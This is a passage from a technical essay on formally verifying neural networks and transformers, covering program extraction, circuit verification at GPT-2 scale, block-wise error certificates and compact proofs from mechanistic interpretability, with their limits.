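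Closed loops remain much harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues report that the computed sets of states become less accurate as the horizon grows, and that splitting them to recover accuracy soon takes a lot of computation. Other methods prove long-term safety with a certificate, such as the barrier certificates used for shields. If the certificate is a neural network, it needs verifying too.

Direct proofs are still possible in some closed loops, such as those with the quadrotor network and the safer of the two robot networks that Jain and colleagues tested. Verifying that robot network took no longer when the robot started further from the wall. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended the same procedure to probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Farooq and Iqbal extracted trees from their drone networks so that they could compute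 collision probabilities. A direct method that could handle several drones at once would remove the gap between the trees and the networks.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

A fair test would give the network and the surrogate the same system, starting states, property, horizon, hardware and time limit. It would use the best available verifier for each, because a poor choice of tool can hide a tree's advantage or create a false one. The test should also include a tree trained without a network, because extraction is unnecessary if that tree performs as well as the extracted one and is just as easy to verify.

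The comparison by Jain and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the surrogate is easier to verify than the network. To settle the question, it would need to cover single trees, larger networks and continuous systems with long horizons, where jumps in a tree's output make verification hardest. It should report the share of starting states for which each verifier found a proof, and confirm each reported failure with an actual run.

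The total time should include training the surrogate and any failed attempts to verify it. Nothing more needs to be counted if the surrogate itself will be deployed, but if the goal is a proof about the network, the total must also include the time to bound the difference between the two models.

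## Extracting verifiable programs from transformers

Most of the controllers that researchers have verified take in a few numbers and choose among a few actions, whereas a language model takes in long stretches of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and chooses each next token from tens of thousands of candidates. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The last layer turns this total into a score for every possible next token.

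### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a way to avoid verifying such networks at all. They would deploy a program extracted from the network, much as the engineer in the braking example could deploy the tree. Their plan has four steps:

1. A neural network learns algorithms and knowledge that nobody knows how to write by hand.
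2. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what the deployed system must and must not do.
3. An AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. An AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof, because the checker rejects any proof that contains an error. A checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, has only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose building hardware that runs code only if it has a valid proof.

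They expect no loss of performance because, like Bastani and colleagues, they think networks are better than programs only at learning. Training can adjust a network's weights a little at a time, while a search through programs can't make such gradual changes. They add that ordinary code could run the finished computation as efficiently, but this is still a conjecture for language models.

The third step could work in two ways. A model might express its own knowledge as code, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take human-level general intelligence, and a safety method that arrives only then could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights, which would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its outputs.

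### Objections about specification and scale

The braking property takes one line to state, but nobody can yet define "harmless to people" precisely enough for a verifier. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that by "provable" he means the laws of physics make the harm impossible. One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA only after a proof of safety. In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool replied that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He added that a proof based on a model of the world still requires someone to show that the model matches reality.

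The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. The proof did not cover the landing itself. According to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepted most of its specific points but argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design provably safe ones, starting with infrastructure such as secure software and hardware. Another commenter agreed that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but saw no way to specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, since that would require describing every system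 it might affect. This objection applies equally to a network and to a program extracted from it, because extraction may make a proof easier to find but doesn't supply the specification.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises a separate objection, that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The speaker also warns that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the model as it actually runs. Tegmark and Omohundro can answer that they would verify only the extracted code, not the weights. But someone would still have to extract that code, and the speaker doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

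### Three ways to verify a circuit

In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), Somani, an independent researcher, studied one small behaviour at a time. The parts of a transformer form a graph, with an edge wherever one part's output is an input to another. Deleting most of the edges, by setting the values they carry to zero, leaves a smaller graph called a circuit. If the circuit still performs a task correctly, it is a possible explanation of how the model performs it.

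One task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and another is to choose a square or curly closing bracket. Somani compares only the scores of the two candidates and ignores all other tokens. For a fixed list of prompts, the verifier checks four properties:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of a prompt don't affect the choice.
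- Each edge is necessary, meaning that deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to ε.

The direct method gives the circuit itself to a solver. This worked for a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task, where circuits of three and six edges satisfied all four properties. The method fails for larger models because attention multiplies pairs of computed numbers, which gives the solver nonlinear formulas it can't handle at that size.

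A second method leaves the circuit unchanged and verifies an external surrogate. Somani trained a small ReLU network to copy a circuit, searched for a short program that explained the network's outputs, and used a solver to check whether the program and the network ever differed. For brackets, the solver found no difference within the range tested. For quotation marks, the program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quotation mark to close, while the surrogate and the original circuit output a single one. The program's answer appears to be correct, so it failed as an explanation because it did not reproduce the network's error. A proof about the surrogate doesn't automatically hold for the circuit.

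The third method replaces part of the model's attention with a program, so the proof covers a mechanism that the modified model runs.

### The result at GPT-2 scale

Somani applied the third method to a model the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. The model used piecewise linear functions in place of some of the usual ones. Further training then made it possible to remove the normalisation steps, which divide by a number that depends on the input. These changes, which prepared the model for verification, raised its prediction loss only slightly, from 3.134 to 3.206.

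Finding a small circuit was harder. In each of three rounds, Somani chose circuits using one set of prompts and tested them on new prompts.

| Round | Prompts used to choose | New prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in the last round made no mistakes, but only because it kept 340 edges and all 144 attention heads. The quotation circuit had 17 edges and made one mistake. Both tasks require finding an opening symbol and choosing the matching closing one, so task difficulty doesn't explain the difference. The model seems to spread bracket matching over many more of its parts than quotation matching. An extraction method may therefore work for one behaviour and fail for another that looks almost the same.

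Somani then stopped looking for a circuit that would work on new prompts and instead specified a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. In two attention heads, Somani replaced the learned calculation of where to attend with short programs based on the identity and position of tokens. The model then needed adjusting to work with these programs.

Retraining the whole model failed. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each did not reach the right choice on every prompt. A later attempt did, but removing both programs then changed none of the model's choices, because the model had learned to do the task without them. The same thing had happened in the 8,000-parameter model. When Somani deleted the two heads from the model before installing any program, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model already had another way to choose correctly on those prompts,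 and retraining had extended it to the other 24.

The solution was to freeze every parameter except the weights that carry information through the program heads. Removing the programs then also removed everything that training could change, so training could not build a new bypass. After this calibration, the model made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts. One of the two programs was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three edges: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the program head, and from the program head to the scores.

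The verifier proved all four properties in about 67 seconds. Deleting any one of the three edges changed the choice on 640 prompts. For robustness, let m be the lead of the chosen token's score over the other's, and let u and v be the lists of weights that turn the residual stream into those two scores. If each number in the residual stream changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between u and v. The choice is therefore safe exactly when

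m > ε·Σₖ |uₖ − vₖ|.

This held on every prompt for ε = 0.01, and the smallest change that could threaten any choice was 0.0151.

### What the GPT-2-scale proof covers

Somani writes, "The verified object is a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model." The proof doesn't show that the original attention heads follow the installed rules, or that the original model has a three-edge circuit. It also doesn't cover the bracket task or any prompt outside the list, and Somani recorded a counterexample just outside that list.

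Within the list, the proof that the circuit matches the reference program amounts to running the circuit on 1,280 prompts with exact arithmetic. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to prove this property. The robustness proof covers infinitely many changes to numbers inside the model, but no new prompts.

The circuit is also only part of the calibrated model, and the other parts still run when the model is used. Somani tested the full model on the 1,280 prompts but did not formally verify it. Because the backup route is still there, the full model needs the program heads for only 24 of those prompts. The comparison between two candidates also doesn't show whether the model will produce a quotation mark at all, which a user would care about. The proof is real, but it supports very few conclusions about what the model will write.

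### Certificates for whole blocks

In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) tried to cover whole models instead of single behaviours. The method builds a surrogate for each transformer block and attaches a certificate, a file that lists the largest error found on a set of prompts and the share of tokens with negligible error. The certificate also contains digital fingerprints of the files involved, so that anyone can repeat the measurements on the same surrogate. Andric applied the method to GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and three blocks of a Llama model with about three billion parameters.

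A theorem combines the block errors into a bound for the whole model. Suppose that block i and its surrogate differ by at most εᵢ on every input, and that neither can magnify a difference in its input by more than a factor Lᵢ. If the two models differ by eᵢ when they reach block i, then afterwards

eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢ·eᵢ + εᵢ.

After the last block, the total error is at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the factor L of every later block. This bound has the same form as the one for errors in a closed loop, with blocks in place of time steps. Andric proved the bound for blocks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

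The theorem is proven, but it needs error limits that hold on every input, and the block errors for TinyLlama come from only ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Andric describes the certificates as evidence restricted to the tested data. The limits computed for the factors L in five blocks also rest partly on calculations that hold only in a small region, and they are large, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had factors of at least 160,000, the theorem would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow beyond 10¹⁰⁰, although the largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.13.

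When surrogates replaced all the blocks, TinyLlama predicted the ten prompts almost exactly as well as before, because each surrogate in these experiments is a copy of the original block with the same weights, run by a different program. The copies differ from the originals only through numerical differences between the two programs, so they are just as large and no easier to verify. Andric's framework could also use simpler surrogates, but their errors would probably be larger, and the bound is already useless with nearly perfect copies.

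### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified description of a network to shorten a proof about the network itself, instead of proving a theorem about the description. The proof has to account for everything the description leaves out, so there is no fidelity gap. A bad description leads to a weak theorem, but the theorem is still about the original network.

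"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and its matrix sizes imply 8,320 parameters. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once.

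In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to build 102 kinds of proof, including the three in the table. The bounds are averages over the 151 networks.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
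|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group much smaller numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention forms a weighted average. If the network is right whenever a sequence contains only its largest number, its last number and one other, it is also right when the sequence mixes several smaller numbers. For each combination, the proof assumes the worst possible order. It needs about four million times less arithmetic than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

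The third proof assumes that every number well below the largest has the worst effect any such number could have, instead of checking each one separately. This shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. Other proofs of about the same length gave bounds from 67% down to almost zero, depending on how they handled the remaining errors. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simple description more closely. Shorter proofs therefore need more understanding of the network, and any inaccuracy in that understanding weakens the bound.

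These are bounds on average accuracy, a weaker kind of property than most of those discussed so far. A bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences unproven, although the networks answer almost all of them correctly.

### Why errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify small errors with no known structure as the main obstacle to proving things about larger models. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice. In that case, even a good understanding of each part would not give a short proof about the whole.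 They suggest that researchers may have to accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of networks trained on a task from abstract algebra. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and formally analyses an MLP layer that earlier studies of addition networks treated as a black box. Researchers wrote the proofs for each task by hand, which would be impractical for a language model.

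*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate that work. A crosscoder is a trained tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network as a combination of a few features from one shared list. The proof follows this description through the network and bounds the error at each layer with the same kind of recurrence as BlockCert. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once, so the proof can't treat them separately. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature activity at a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%.

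This gives a useful bound for a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model is still too loose to establish anything. The paper presents the full proof as possible only in principle.

### The distance to models in use

The largest transformers with whole-network bounds in Gross and colleagues' experiments are tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 100 million times as many as the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The GPT-2-scale model is about 8,000 times smaller than Kimi K2, and its proof covers only one three-edge circuit.

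GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, compared with the 1,280 that Somani verified. More computing power will not make it feasible to check them all one by one. A proof needs a description that covers many prompts at once, as Gross and colleagues found for their small networks.

The most convincing advance would be a useful bound that covers all the layers of an ordinary language model together and holds on a set of prompts too large to list. Software would produce the proof, without anyone writing a new explanation by hand. Whether the model had a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion would matter less, because present methods already fail on much smaller models, when errors pass through several layers. For people who want to deploy the extracted program, the equivalent advance would be a program that performs a broad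 language task about as well as the network and satisfies a specification its users care about.

In a smaller test, Somani plans to install a program for the bracket task, which needed all 144 heads. If a few edges are enough there too, a behaviour that a model spreads across all its heads can still be rebuilt in a form that a verifier can handle. That would favour designing models for verification over searching trained models for small circuits, though the proof would still apply only to the rebuilt model.
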